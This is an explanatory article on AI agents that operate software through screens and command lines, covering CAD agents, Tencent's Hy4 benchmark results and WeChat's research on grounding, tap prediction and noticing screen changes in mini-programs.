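On SolidWorks parts, ComActor's success rate was 52% after the first stage, 76% after the second and 81% after the third. Most of the improvement after the first stage came from learning to respond to errors. On combined tasks, the final agent scored between 58% and 87%. Its SolidWorks scores on these tasks were 75%, 61% and 58%, although the paper describes the agent as consistently above 80%.

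#### How far the result reaches

The zeros for screen use are striking, but the team tested only two models that way, GPT-5 and the small open model it built ComActor from. GPT-5 was already old by the summer of 2026, and 35 turns is not many for a task that may need hundreds of operations.

Newer models can do some CAD work through the screen. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in FreeCAD and CloudCompare, a program for 3D scans. Using only the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 63.3% of them and GPT-5.4 completed 46.9%. These scores are not comparable with ComCADBench's because the programs and tasks are different.

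ComActor also had an advantage over the general models because its training data and the benchmark drew on the same three public collections of designs. On CADPrompt, an outside set of 200 tasks, it still produced shapes much closer to the correct ones than specialised rivals did. But 7.5% to 11% of its scripts failed to run, depending on the CAD program, compared with 1.6% to 6.3% for the rivals.

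ComCADBench also tests editability only indirectly. It compares parts as STL files, which contain a shape's surface but not the steps that produced it, so the bracket with its hole in the wrong relation to the edge would pass. Some tasks require a later edit, but an agent can pass those by rewriting its whole script, without leaving a file that an engineer could easily change.

Specialised training on CAD can greatly improve even a small model, but that doesn't mean Tencent's training did the same for Hy4. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, another CAD benchmark, up from 83.3% for its predecessor, so general models are improving as well.

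### Should every program have a command line?

COM works because Microsoft and the CAD companies built the connection. In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) propose building a connection for any program that has a usable layer beneath its graphical interface. They argue that if software can check a finished file, software can often create it too. For instance, a diagram is a text file that lists shapes and connections, so an agent has little reason to drag the shapes with a mouse.

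The system guides a coding agent through the conversion. The agent studies how the program stores its data and which internal functions its buttons call, then writes a set of commands, tests them and adds instructions for other agents. For Blender, it produced 53 public commands, such as `object add cube --name Body --location 0,0,0`.

These commands change a text description of the scene rather than the Blender file itself, which is binary and hard for an agent to inspect. The agent can read the description, compare it with an earlier version or undo changes to it. To produce a picture, the system turns the description into a `bpy` script and runs it in the real Blender, much as in the table example. It then checks that the picture exists, since a program can report success without producing anything.

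When Yang and colleagues wrote the paper, they had a catalogue of 65 such interfaces, plus 18 that other people had made. They report that agents make 87.8% of the calls to the catalogue. This is evidence that people can build these interfaces and that agents use them, but the paper did not measure whether agents complete more tasks with them.

Zhou and colleagues compared agents using CLI-Anything's commands with agents using the screen on 440 tasks in 18 programs. The best command-line agent completed 48.2% of the tasks, while the best screen agent completed 59.1%. The command-line agent was faster, averaging 188 seconds per task against 456. It also completed more of the CAD and 3D tasks, 67.3% against 46.9%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it on those tasks using only the screen.

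The main weakness was missing commands. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the tests checked. When the researchers added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They used the tests to decide what to add, so this figure is an upper limit and not what a user should expect. Their rules also stopped agents from changing files with their own scripts, the method Hy4 used in 爱范儿's trial. So the result is a fair test of ready-made commands, but it probably underestimates what an agent can do with Python and `bpy`.

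A more basic objection is that much commercial software can't be converted this way. Blender is open source and has a complete Python interface. Other programs keep their data in undocumented formats or on the vendor's servers, and an agent can operate them only through the screen. Yang and colleagues accept that some software is too opaque for their method and will still need an agent that can see and click.

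They did manage one difficult case, the card game *Slay the Spire II*, which has no ready-made interface for agents. They loaded their own code into the running game, where it could read the cards and call the game's functions, and gave agents 28 commands for playing. A hobbyist can feasibly do this with a game, but a company that did the same to its accounting software would risk breaking it with every update and might violate its licence.

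The problem also affects benchmarks. *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of computer tasks with automatic checks, compares agents that use the screen with one that uses the command line, but it had to exclude many programs because an agent could do nothing useful in them from a command line. On the remaining 343 tasks, the agents using the screen still completed more than the command-line agent, although they took at least twice as long.

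Phone apps have the same limitation. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found command-line agents competitive on phones, but they could use only functions accessible from a terminal. To use apps whose functions are available only through their own screens, an agent needs either the app owner's cooperation or the ability to operate a screen it has never seen before.

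## What the tests of Hy4 show

A good test of computer use makes an agent operate software it didn't write, then checks what changed. The best-known such test is OSWorld, which Lai and colleagues used for ComputerRL. The figures in Tencent's press release come from other kinds of tests, mostly of office work, finance and coding.

### Operating a screen

In OSWorld, according to a review by the research group Epoch AI, the agent gets an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. When the agent finishes, a program checks the result. For example, if the task is to switch GIMP to a light theme, the program can look in GIMP's settings. An agent that opens the right menu but never changes the theme gets no credit.

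XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, announced a corrected version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) after users reported faulty tasks. People complete 72.4% of the tasks, according to gentic.news, a site that ranks AI agents. The best models now do better. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 7 August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, working without a written list of screen elements or running code. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%. The ranking is older than GPT-6 Astra and Hy4, so the leading models of autumn 2026 may score higher.

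Tencent's press release describes Hy4's computer use but gives no score for it. The launch reports by 凤凰网 and Radar Digital, *Tencent Hy4* (2026), list results on other tests but none on OSWorld. These results don't show how close Hy4 would come to Claude Fable 5 on that test.

Tencent's model team said in a question-and-answer session on 21 November that it leaves out benchmarks on which scores have saturated and reports newer ones, such as Agents' Last Exam, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). Scores on OSWorld-Verified are nearing saturation, but a score on it would still distinguish a model that clicks well from one that doesn't.

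Epoch AI concludes that a near-perfect score on *OSWorld* would show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. A Chinese office would still not know whether the model could use WeChat's desktop application or a supplier's old stock system. OSWorld 2.0, which the *OSWorld* team released in June 2026, is more demanding. It includes long workflows, in which Yuan and colleagues found that agents lost track of constraints.

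*姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗？*, published on 1 December by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, has the most detailed account of Hy4's clicking since 智东西's trial in WeChat. Hy4 had built a teaching website with a moving 3D model of a four-cylinder engine. WorkBuddy, running Hy4, then opened the site in Chrome, pressed play and pause, changed the speed and stepped through the engine's cycle. When the browser window changed size, a click aimed at fixed coordinates missed its button. WorkBuddy recovered by selecting the button as an element of the page instead.

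In a desktop program without good accessibility data, the agent would have had to take a new screenshot and work out again where to click. Hy4 had also built the site itself, with clearly labelled controls, so this test was easier than one on an unfamiliar program.

### Using the command line

The evidence is better for the command line. Vals AI, an independent tester, gave the preview and final versions of Hy4 a set of tasks to complete by typing commands in a terminal. Radar Digital reports that the preview completed 8.08% of them and the final version 39.39%, which would fit 8 and 39 successes in 99 attempts. That is a large improvement between releases ten weeks apart, although the final version still failed about six times in ten.

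Tencent's model card lists the preview at 92.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its low score. A model can evidently answer those questions and still fail almost every task in a terminal, where it has to act, read the result and correct its mistakes.

In October, a contributor added another result to Tencent's Hugging Face page for the preview: 15 of 77 tasks solved, or 19%, on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0. The 19% can't be compared with the 8% from Vals AI, which used different tasks. The result is mainly useful as a baseline, because running the final version on the same 77 tasks would show how much of the improvement carries over to longer jobs.

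Agent Arena rates models on long tasks that real users bring to it. It had collected more than 12,000 sessions with Hy4 by early November, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). Hy4's overall score was +5.4%, which is a relative score, not the share of tasks completed. It ranked 13th overall and first among Chinese models. The fifth place that also appeared in headlines is Tencent's rank among laboratories.

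Arena also scores several skills separately. Hy4 ranked 20th for running shell commands reliably, up from 41st for the preview, and 11th for tasks that users confirmed as successful. It may rank higher on confirmed success because it often recovers from failed commands, or because some tasks need few commands. Its median cost was $0.57 per task, compared with about $1.47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model. No model on the list scored higher than Hy4 at the same or lower cost.

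Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the nine, but not OSWorld. Hy4 scored 35 points on the current version, according to 雷峰网.

| Evaluation | Hy4 preview | Hy4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (practical tasks) | 53.21% | 59.35%, 13th of 33 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 score higher |
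| Vals AI, terminal tasks | 8.08% | 39.39% | not reported |
| Agent Arena, overall | +1.1%, 25th | +5.4%, 13th | all other Chinese models score lower |
| Agent Arena, shell commands | 41st | +6.2%, 20th | not reported |
| Artificial Analysis index | not reported | 35 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 |

The ranking of the Chinese models depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of Hy4 on the Artificial Analysis index but behind it in Agent Arena, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is slightly behind Hy4 on one index and ahead on the other. Hy4 does better than the preview in every comparison between them, and this improvement is the firmest result here.

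### WorkBuddy and finance

Tencent's headline result is from an evaluation of office work on WorkBuddy, in which Hy4 had an average score of 83.18 and a pass rate of 96.15%. Tencent says Hy4 came first in nine of twelve scenarios "within the mainland Chinese market", which probably excludes the leading American models. Tencent doesn't explain in the release what counts as a pass or how many tasks there were. The pass rate fits 25 passes out of 26, but also 150 out of 156. Tencent also developed Hy4 and WorkBuddy together, so Hy4 was tested in the harness that suits it best.

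For its finance test, Tencent says it recruited 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, and about 70% had more than five years' experience. They scored answers to 579 real tasks without knowing which model had written each one. Hy4 averaged 3.04 out of 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both 2.68.

Hy4's lead over DeepSeek is small enough to be luck. Tencent gives no margin of error, but a rough one is easy to work out. Assume that each model got one score per task and that scores typically vary by about 0.8 points around their average. If the models' scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference between two averages is:

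√2 × 0.8 / √579 ≈ 0.047

The lead of 0.07 is only one and a half times that, while the lead of 0.36 over Kimi is more than seven times that. An earlier test of the preview shows how little 0.07 means. In that test, 163 Tencent experts rated 203 engineering tasks, and the preview beat GLM-5.3 by the same margin, 2.99 to 2.92. Tencent reports that the preview won 46.8% of the individual comparisons, tied 12.8% and lost 40.4%.

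Hy4 probably does lead Kimi in finance. Tencent trained it on tens of thousands of tasks drawn from fund research, securities analysis and similar work. Kimi scores 11 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests that Hy4's strength in finance doesn't extend to everything.

Some of Tencent's other figures are hard to use. Dotson notes that Tencent reported a 19.1% improvement on a game-development benchmark without releasing the underlying scores. In an internal search test, Hy4's hallucination rate (how often it made things up) fell from 12.95% to 7.2% according to the English release, but from 15.76% to 5.45% according to 凤凰网. Both sources report that errors caused by guessing fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. That would be valuable in an agent, since Yuan and colleagues found that guessing instead of asking is one of the ways agents fail in long workflows. But the test was about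 searching for information, and an agent that reports facts carefully can still guess which of two similar buttons to press.

### Why a good document is weak evidence

Hy4 did well in 爱范儿's office trial. The tester gave it a folder of research papers and asked for a slide deck on each, a spreadsheet comparing them and a written report. In half an hour, Hy4 produced 14 decks in a consistent style, the spreadsheet and a 19-page Word document. The tester found the spreadsheet surprisingly complete, with details that Hy4 could only have got by reading the papers.

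Hy4 could have done all this without opening PowerPoint, because a short Python script can create a slide deck, add a title and place a chart. 爱范儿 likewise says that the model understands, plans and judges, while the tools read, calculate, render and write the files. The trial therefore tests comprehension, writing and scripting, but hardly tests whether Hy4 can operate software by clicking.

In an unfamiliar company program, an agent may not be able to complete a task by writing a file. To record a delivery, it has to find the right form, notice that a field is greyed out until a warehouse is selected, choose from a list that shows only ten suppliers at a time, and check that the program saved the entry. A model could be excellent at making slides and still fail to notice that it has to select a warehouse first.

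Mistakes in a live system can also be harder to catch before they do harm. Someone can correct a wrong figure in a slide deck before sending it, but a wrong entry in a live system may already have changed the stock count or sent an order by the time anyone looks. The people who scored Hy4's finance answers judged finished work, so their scores are little help in assessing what might have gone wrong along the way.

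### Several rounds of work

爱范儿 also tried Hy4 on larger projects. Hy4 built a simple, playable browser version of a mobile game from a recording in thirty minutes. A shooting game took longer to get right. The first version had breaking bottles, sound and a score, but the tester thought it didn't feel enough like a game and sent a reference video for another round.

A copy of Flighty, a flight-tracking app, also needed further rounds. Hy4 reproduced the app's functions, including those that require a subscription, but the design looked generic. The copy was much better after the tester asked for changes, though it still had errors in the flight data and maps, some of which needed outside APIs. Both projects fit 爱范儿's overall verdict that complex work takes several rounds.

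Repeated rounds of correction are acceptable for a game, because each round starts from a working draft. They are a bigger problem when an agent is operating a live business system, because the first attempt has already changed something. Hy4 ranked 14th on Agent Arena's measure of how well a model responds to correction.

雷峰网's engine website shows how much Hy4 can correct without help. It gave the same request to Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both in WorkBuddy, and both delivered a working site:

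| | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 min 11 s | 72 min 39 s |
| Requests to the model | 97 | 106 |
| Input tokens | 13.92 million | 9.38 million |
| Output tokens | 133,300 | 47,100 |

Hy4 opened its own site in the browser and found that a legend covered the crankshaft and a hint hid the cylinder numbers. It fixed the layout, then wrote 55 automatic checks, all of which passed. The layout repair is more convincing than the checks, because a model that is wrong about how an engine works can write the same error into its checks.

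Hy4 was faster despite producing nearly three times as many tokens, but it's unclear from a single run whether this was because of the model or the server load. At list prices, its run cost between 7 yuan, if all the input was cached, and 86 yuan, if none was.

### Checking too much

Hy4's long outputs may result from weaknesses that Tencent has acknowledged. In the preview's model card, Tencent wrote that the model spent longer than necessary reasoning about complex tasks and tended to over-verify its own work. The final version still has at least the first problem. According to Yicai Global, the team said in the November question-and-answer session that overlong reasoning was a known issue in Hy4 and the hardest behaviour to fix in the later stages of training. For Hy4 flash, the team used reinforcement learning to keep the reasoning shorter.

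Some on-screen checking is worthwhile, but it is expensive. If Hy4 took one unnecessary look at the screen after each action in a 50-step task, the number of requests would double to 100. Because of the rereading, the cost would roughly triple, from 1.8 yuan to about 5.3 yuan on the same assumptions as before. The user would also wait twice as long to use the mouse again.

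## How WeChat's researchers train models to operate unfamiliar screens

An agent that orders coffee in WeChat may have to use a mini-program it has never seen. There are millions of mini-programs, all laid out differently, so nobody can record demonstrations for each one. 虎嗅网's *豆包向左，微信向右* (2026) argues that getting millions of developers to build APIs for agents was also unrealistic in the short term. A model therefore has to learn from a sample of screens and apply those lessons to the rest.

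WeChat's researchers published three papers in 2026 on parts of this problem. POINTS-GUI-G is a model that finds controls on a screenshot, UI-Oceanus is a method for teaching a model what a tap will do, and DiffSpot tests whether models notice small changes between two screenshots.

In a limited test in June, WeChat's assistant could already handle most of an order for an iced Americano, according to DoNews's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026). It opened the Luckin or Starbucks mini-program and selected the drink, then left the user to confirm and pay. An agent that did this by looking at the screen and tapping would have to find the right button, anticipate what the tap would do, and check that it worked.

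### Finding the button

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-GUI-G*, trained a grounding model with 8 billion parameters. Many teams start from a model that is already good at grounding, such as Qwen3-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues deliberately started from their own POINTS-1.5, which was poor at it, because they wanted to master the whole process. (They did replace its language component with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.)

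WeChat's researchers combined 13 public datasets with examples of their own. Some datasets gave positions in pixels and others as fractions of the screen, so they converted everything to fractions with three decimal places. They also reduced the tasks to giving either the box around a control or the point at its centre.

Many of the public labels were wrong. To find the bad ones, the team ran OmniParser-v2, which detects text and icons on a screenshot, and measured how much of each labelled box the detected elements covered. If a labelled box contains 4,000 pixels and a detected button covers 3,000 of them, the label scores 0.75. A label on an empty part of the page scores 0. The team kept only labels that scored above a set threshold. This removes a lot of errors, but can also remove a correct label if the detector misses an unusual button.

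The remaining examples were often too easy, with a few large buttons on a mostly empty page. The team ranked pages by the number of elements and how widely they were spread, using entropy. If *p* is the share of elements in each cell of a grid, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy is 0 when four buttons are all in one cell and log 4, or about 1.39, when each is in a different cell. The full measure also includes the spread along several directions.

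To get harder examples, the team had language models write web pages that imitate crowded professional programs such as the code editor VS Code. The team also overlapped several windows on a desktop background, so that the model had to find a control among distractions.

#### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the model learned from the labelled examples. The team's earlier models had kept the vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, fixed during training. Training it too this time improved the results substantially.

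To save memory, the team at first limited training images to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, but it tested the model on larger ones. Raising the training limit and shrinking the test images added more than ten points to its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark OpenAI also used for GPT-6 Astra.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model tried each task eight times, and the team dropped tasks that it already got right more than three-quarters of the time. The reward for a predicted point (*x*, *y*) depends only on whether it falls inside the control's box:

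*R* = 1 if *x*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*₂ and *y*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *y*₂, otherwise 0

Suppose the iced Americano button extends from 0.80 to 0.96 of a phone screen's width and from 0.62 to 0.66 of its height. The answer (0.880, 0.641) is inside the button and scores 1. The answer (0.880, 0.668) scores 0 because, on a screen 2,400 pixels tall, it is 19 pixels below the button, where a tap would do nothing. A program can check this instantly, without a person or another model to judge the answer. The training then compares the eight attempts using the same formula as ComputerRL.

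The reward trains the model only to hit the button named in the instruction. Another part of the agent has to work out which button an order needs, for example that "an iced Americano, less ice" requires opening the options menu first.

#### How good is the result?

Among models of similar size, POINTS-GUI-G came first on three of the five benchmarks Zhao and colleagues used. It did not come first on ScreenSpot-Pro, where their own comparison lists three models with higher scores. Zhao and colleagues do call their results state-of-the-art, but their paper doesn't support the claims 虎嗅网 attributed to it in June, that the model had the highest score on ScreenSpot-Pro and was the best in the world at finding buttons.

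Other models have since moved further ahead. *BiGrounder* and *MHVF*, two papers from the autumn, include these later results:

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 59.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Seed1.8 | 73.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2% | *BiGrounder* (2026) |
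| BiGrounder-4B | 66.6% | *BiGrounder* |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, with zoom | 80.1% | *MHVF* (2026) |
| KV-Ground-8B | 80.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.5, with cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | OpenAI |

Some of these gains come from looking at the screenshot more than once. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), a method that re-examines the relevant part of the screen raised a Qwen3-VL model's score by 13.9 points, to 68.7%. Accuracy on icons in office programs rose from 35.8% to 67.9%. The model could evidently recognise many of these icons, but only after a second look.

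ScreenSpot-Pro is also a poor guide to how well a model can use mini-programs. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), its 1,581 examples come from 23 applications for professional work such as CAD, programming and scientific software. A mini-program on a phone has fewer and larger controls. On the mobile part of ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark, POINTS-GUI-G located 99.0% of text controls and 91.0% of icons. At those rates, it would have about a 90% chance of hitting every target in a ten-tap task if they were all text controls, but only about 39% if they were all icons.

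Zhao and colleagues list no mini-programs in their training data or benchmarks. 虎嗅网 describes the model as taking a screenshot of a mini-program and finding its order button. The model may well be able to do this, but the paper doesn't measure it.

### Predicting what a tap will do

An agent can recognize a button without knowing what clicking it will do. In *UI-Oceanus*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that correctly identifies a "submit" button and assumes that clicking it submits the form. If a field is empty, the click brings up an error message instead. The team, from WeChat, Peking University and other institutions, wanted a model to learn such consequences from experience.

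Unlike POINTS-GUI-G, this work used real mini-programs. For a month, software on 50 machines explored them without human help, tapping and typing largely at random. Each time, it saved the screenshot before the action, the action itself and the screenshot after it. This produced 20.8 million examples, which the team filtered in three steps:

- Removing pages with the same structure but different content left 8.2 million.
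- Removing examples in which the screen looked unchanged left 4.3 million.
- Removing system errors and display faults, with the help of a vision model, left 3.4 million.

The second filter may have missed some important changes because it compares compact fingerprints of the two screenshots, which can overlook small differences. For example, an ordering agent has to understand when a cart's counter goes from 1 to 2, even though almost nothing on the screen changes.

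A large Qwen model then looked at each pair of screenshots and described in words what had happened. The new model's task was to predict that description from the first screenshot and the action alone. For the coffee order, it would see the menu and the action `click 880 641`, and might have to predict that a panel opens with choices of size, ice and sugar. Training minimises the loss:

*L* = −log *P*(description of the next screen | current screenshot, action)

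The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct description. If the model predicted that the drink would go straight into the cart, it would assign a low probability to the description of the options panel, and training would raise that probability.

The finished training set had about 5 million samples and 3.2 billion tokens, as 虎嗅网 reports. Screen prediction made up 70% of it, grounding 10%, and general images and text the other 20%, which were included to stop the model from forgetting its other abilities. The screens and their changes came from real mini-programs, and only the descriptions were synthetic. 虎嗅网 instead says that UI-Oceanus simulates taps and page changes because training in real mini-programs would be too slow and unstable.

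#### Why predict forwards?

Wu and colleagues also tried the task in other directions. They scored each version by how often three small models, on average, chose exactly the right next action after further training. Without any of this extra data, the models were right 51.0% of the time. Training them to predict the next screen raised this to 54.4%, while training them to identify which action connected two screenshots lowered it to 48.2%.

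This is surprising because an agent has to choose actions. The team thinks the second task was too easy. If a page about an iced Americano comes after a menu, the model can guess that someone tapped the iced Americano, and its answer is only a few numbers long. To predict a whole page, it has to learn much more about how mini-programs work.

The finished agent is instructed to examine the screen, check whether earlier actions worked, and choose the next action. What it learned from the prediction task is stored in its parameters, so it is faster than an agent that consults a separate simulator. But it does not write out a prediction before each tap, so nobody can compare its predictions with what happened.

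#### Where the 21.9% comes from

In the UI-Oceanus paper, "cold start" is the first training stage after the prediction training, in which the model learns to follow instructions by imitating simple examples. 虎嗅网 reported that UI-Oceanus raised navigation success by 21.9% in "cold start" tests, but took the term to mean that the agent was facing completely unfamiliar mini-programs.

The 21.9% is also a relative gain. Wu and colleagues gave their agents 149 tasks in live mini-programs, and people checked the results. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rates were:

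| Stage of training | Without prediction training | With it | Extra tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation ("cold start") | 24.2% | 29.5% | 8 |
| Then practice on single steps | 32.2% | 38.9% | 10 |
| Then practice on whole tasks | 39.6% | 44.3% | 7 |

The 21.9% gain is an increase of 5.3 percentage points, or eight more tasks out of 149. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.1 points, so the result could easily be luck. The prediction training also helped at both later stages and with a smaller Qwen model, which is more convincing, although all of these comparisons used the same 149 tasks.

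The team found a similar result in a larger test on 8,000 recorded mini-program tasks that were not in the training data. All seven models they tried chose the right action more often after prediction training, by an average of 3.7 points. More data generally helped, although the largest Qwen3-VL model did worse with half of the data than with a quarter of it. It scored best with all of the data.

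Wu and colleagues kept some mini-programs out of the training data and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on them separately, asking it to name five things that would appear on the next page. Training raised its score on these unfamiliar mini-programs from 43.1% to 56.9%. It scored lower, 53.1%, on the mini-programs it had trained on, so it had not simply memorised particular pages. This is the best evidence in the three papers that a model can apply what it learns to a new mini-program, but the test measured prediction, not completed orders.

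Even the best agent completed only 44.3% of the live tasks, compared with 46.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 49.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Those two general models used a separate grounding model but had no special training on mini-programs. WeChat's approach can bring a much smaller model close to their performance, which matters for a service with over a billion users.

General models have improved since. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tested models on Chinese and Western phone apps. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each completed about 60% of the tasks in the Chinese apps. In Ele.me, a food-delivery app and the closest match to a coffee order, Claude completed 72.5% and Gemini 55%. These are full apps with different tasks, so the scores don't show how the models would do on Wu and colleagues' 149 tasks.

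### Noticing what changed

After tapping the button, the agent takes another screenshot and has to work out whether the drink is in the cart. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying skill with a game of spot the difference.

The researchers started with real web pages and had a language model rewrite each one as a self-contained file. They then changed one property of one element, such as the colour of a button or a few characters of text, and took screenshots before and after. They discarded pairs in which the edit had no visible effect or changed anything outside the chosen element, for example by shifting the rest of the page.

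The team produced 3,900 pairs of screenshots with a known difference, covering 13 types of change at three levels of difficulty. They added 500 identical pairs to catch models that invent differences. They told each model that something might have changed and asked it to list every difference it could see.

None of the 13 models did well. These are five of them:

| Model | All changes found | Easy changes | Hard changes | Identical pairs with invented changes |
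|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 60.5% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 54.2% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 41.2% | 21.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 5.1% | 9.6% | 2.6% | 0% |

Qwen was right on every identical pair because it reported hardly any changes. A language model marked the answers. Three people checked 477 of its decisions, and the majority agreed with 97.1% of them.

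How often models noticed a change depended more on its type than on its size. Gemini found 87.0% of changes that moved a whole row of elements. The best score for altered text was 70.3%, from Claude Opus 4.7, probably because a model can read both versions and compare the words. The best score for a change in the direction of a colour gradient was only 26.7%, even though such changes affect many pixels. Across the 13 types, the number of changed pixels had almost no correlation with how often models noticed the change (*r* = −0.08).

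DiffSpot only tests whether models can recognise these changes, although 虎嗅网 described it as a project that trains them to do so. 虎嗅网 was right that models struggle with the task and that this is the weakest of the three steps.

It is less clear how much this matters for a coffee order. DiffSpot uses mostly English web pages at desktop size, includes no mini-programs, and leaves phone screens to future work. Many of its changes are cosmetic, such as slightly rounder corners, which an agent can safely ignore. An agent that has just added a drink to a cart can also check the cart rather than search the whole screen for changes. But a counter that goes from 1 to 2 differs by a single character, which is the hardest level of text change in DiffSpot.

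### How one coffee becomes two

The agent finds the "+" beside the iced Americano and taps it. The drink goes into the cart, and a small "1" appears on the cart icon at the bottom of the screen. The rest of the page stays the same.

If the agent misses the "1", the two screenshots look identical to it, so it concludes that the tap failed and reasonably taps the "+" again. The cart now contains two coffees. When the agent opens the cart, it finds an iced Americano, as expected, and continues to checkout.

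More accurate clicking doesn't prevent this, because both taps hit the right button. The check can even make things worse. Suppose 98 of every 100 taps work, but the agent overlooks one successful tap in ten and repeats it. About ten orders in a hundred will then have an extra coffee. Without the check, two orders in a hundred would be missing the coffee, which is much easier to notice at checkout.

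The same mistake is more serious at the end of the order. After someone taps "submit order", the button may turn pale for a few seconds while the shop processes the request. An agent that misses the change and taps again could place two orders, unless the shop's system recognises the duplicate. In the June test, WeChat's assistant left the final confirmation and payment to the user, who could notice a quantity of 2 or a doubled price before paying.

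An agent can avoid most of this by checking whether an action worked before repeating it. It can open the cart and read the quantity, or look in the order history for an order from the last minute, instead of comparing two screenshots. Training like UI-Oceanus's could help, because a model that predicts a number will appear on the cart can use that prediction to decide where to look.

Many benchmarks look only at the final state of the screen. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises them because they show whether an agent finished a task but not how reliably it carried it out. For example, an agent that buys two iced Americanos instead of one would pass a test that checks only for an order confirmation page.

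### Does WeChat AI use these models?

Commentators have suggested that these three papers describe how WeChat AI works, but Tencent has not confirmed that any of the three projects runs in it. In the 虎嗅网 article of 5 June, the writer acknowledged not having seen the assistant and having pieced together a rough outline from research papers and job advertisements. Four days later, another commentary on the same site presented the three projects as components of auto mode, the option in which Tencent generates skills from a mini-program's source code.

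The papers don't describe a single system. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen models, and when they needed a separate grounding model, they used one based on Qwen rather than POINTS-GUI-G. Zhang and colleagues tested neither POINTS-GUI-G nor a model trained with UI-Oceanus. WeChat's engineers could have combined the work privately, but the published experiments don't show how well the combination would perform.

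Reports also differ on whether the assistant taps on screens at all. The service terms quoted by 虎嗅网 allow WeChat AI to "operate" mini-programs and also to generate and call skills from their code. 虎嗅's *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026) takes auto mode to mean that the assistant learns to use the existing pages. A developer told DoNews that WeChat was essentially turning mini-programs into interfaces that a model can call through MCP. In that case, the assistant could add an iced Americano by calling a function with the drink and the quantity, without a screenshot.

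None of this research is about Hy4. POINTS-GUI-G and the UI-Oceanus agents are separate, much smaller models that came out months before Hy4, and the 13 models in DiffSpot did not include any Hy model. The scores of all these models don't show how well Hy4 would find a button in a mini-program. Hy4's success in WeChat's desktop application is also not evidence that these methods work.

A model that can operate unfamiliar screens may still need permission to use a mini-program, even if it doesn't need the developer's help. 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*, published on 28 October, reports that WeChat AI cannot recommend or call a mini-program that has not joined the scheme.

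## How WeChat decides which agents may operate mini-programs

On 8 June 2026, WeChat published the rules for joining the scheme, and 证券时报网's *微信AI开放小程序接口* (2026) sets them out. Developers can join through auto mode, development mode, or both.

### Auto mode

In auto mode, the developer gives permission and does no extra programming. Every version of a mini-program has to pass WeChat's review before release. At that point Tencent reads the source code and analyses the pages so that WeChat AI can operate them directly.

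The service terms, as 虎嗅网 quotes them, cover "automatically generating and calling skills based on the mini-program's code". They also cover users accessing and operating the mini-program through WeChat AI. The terms therefore allow both calling skills and working through the mini-program's pages, but Tencent hasn't explained when it uses each method.

The two techniques draw on different information. Suppose a coffee shop's menu has a "+" button beside each drink. In the mini-program's code, the button and the function behind it might look like this:

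```
<button bindtap="addToCart" data-id="{{drink.id}}">+</button>

addToCart(e) {
  if (!this.data.size) {
    wx.showToast({ title: "Choose a size first" })
    return
  }
  wx.request({
    url: "https://api.coffee.example/cart",
    method: "POST",
    data: { drink: e.currentTarget.dataset.id,
            size: this.data.size, quantity: 1 }
  })
}
```

An agent working from a screenshot sees only a "+" and has to guess what it does. The mini-program's code shows that one tap adds one drink, and that the tap fails if the customer hasn't chosen a size. UI-Oceanus had to learn consequences like these from millions of recorded taps. From the code, Tencent could generate a skill such as `add_to_cart(drink, size)`, which needs no coordinates and still works if a designer moves the button.

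But the code doesn't contain today's menu. The shop's server fills in `drink.id` and the prices when the page opens, and the shop usually doesn't share the server's code. The code above therefore doesn't show whether the iced Americano has sold out, or whether the server will reject an order placed after closing time. The screen does show a sold-out label, and it also shows when an advertisement has covered the menu.

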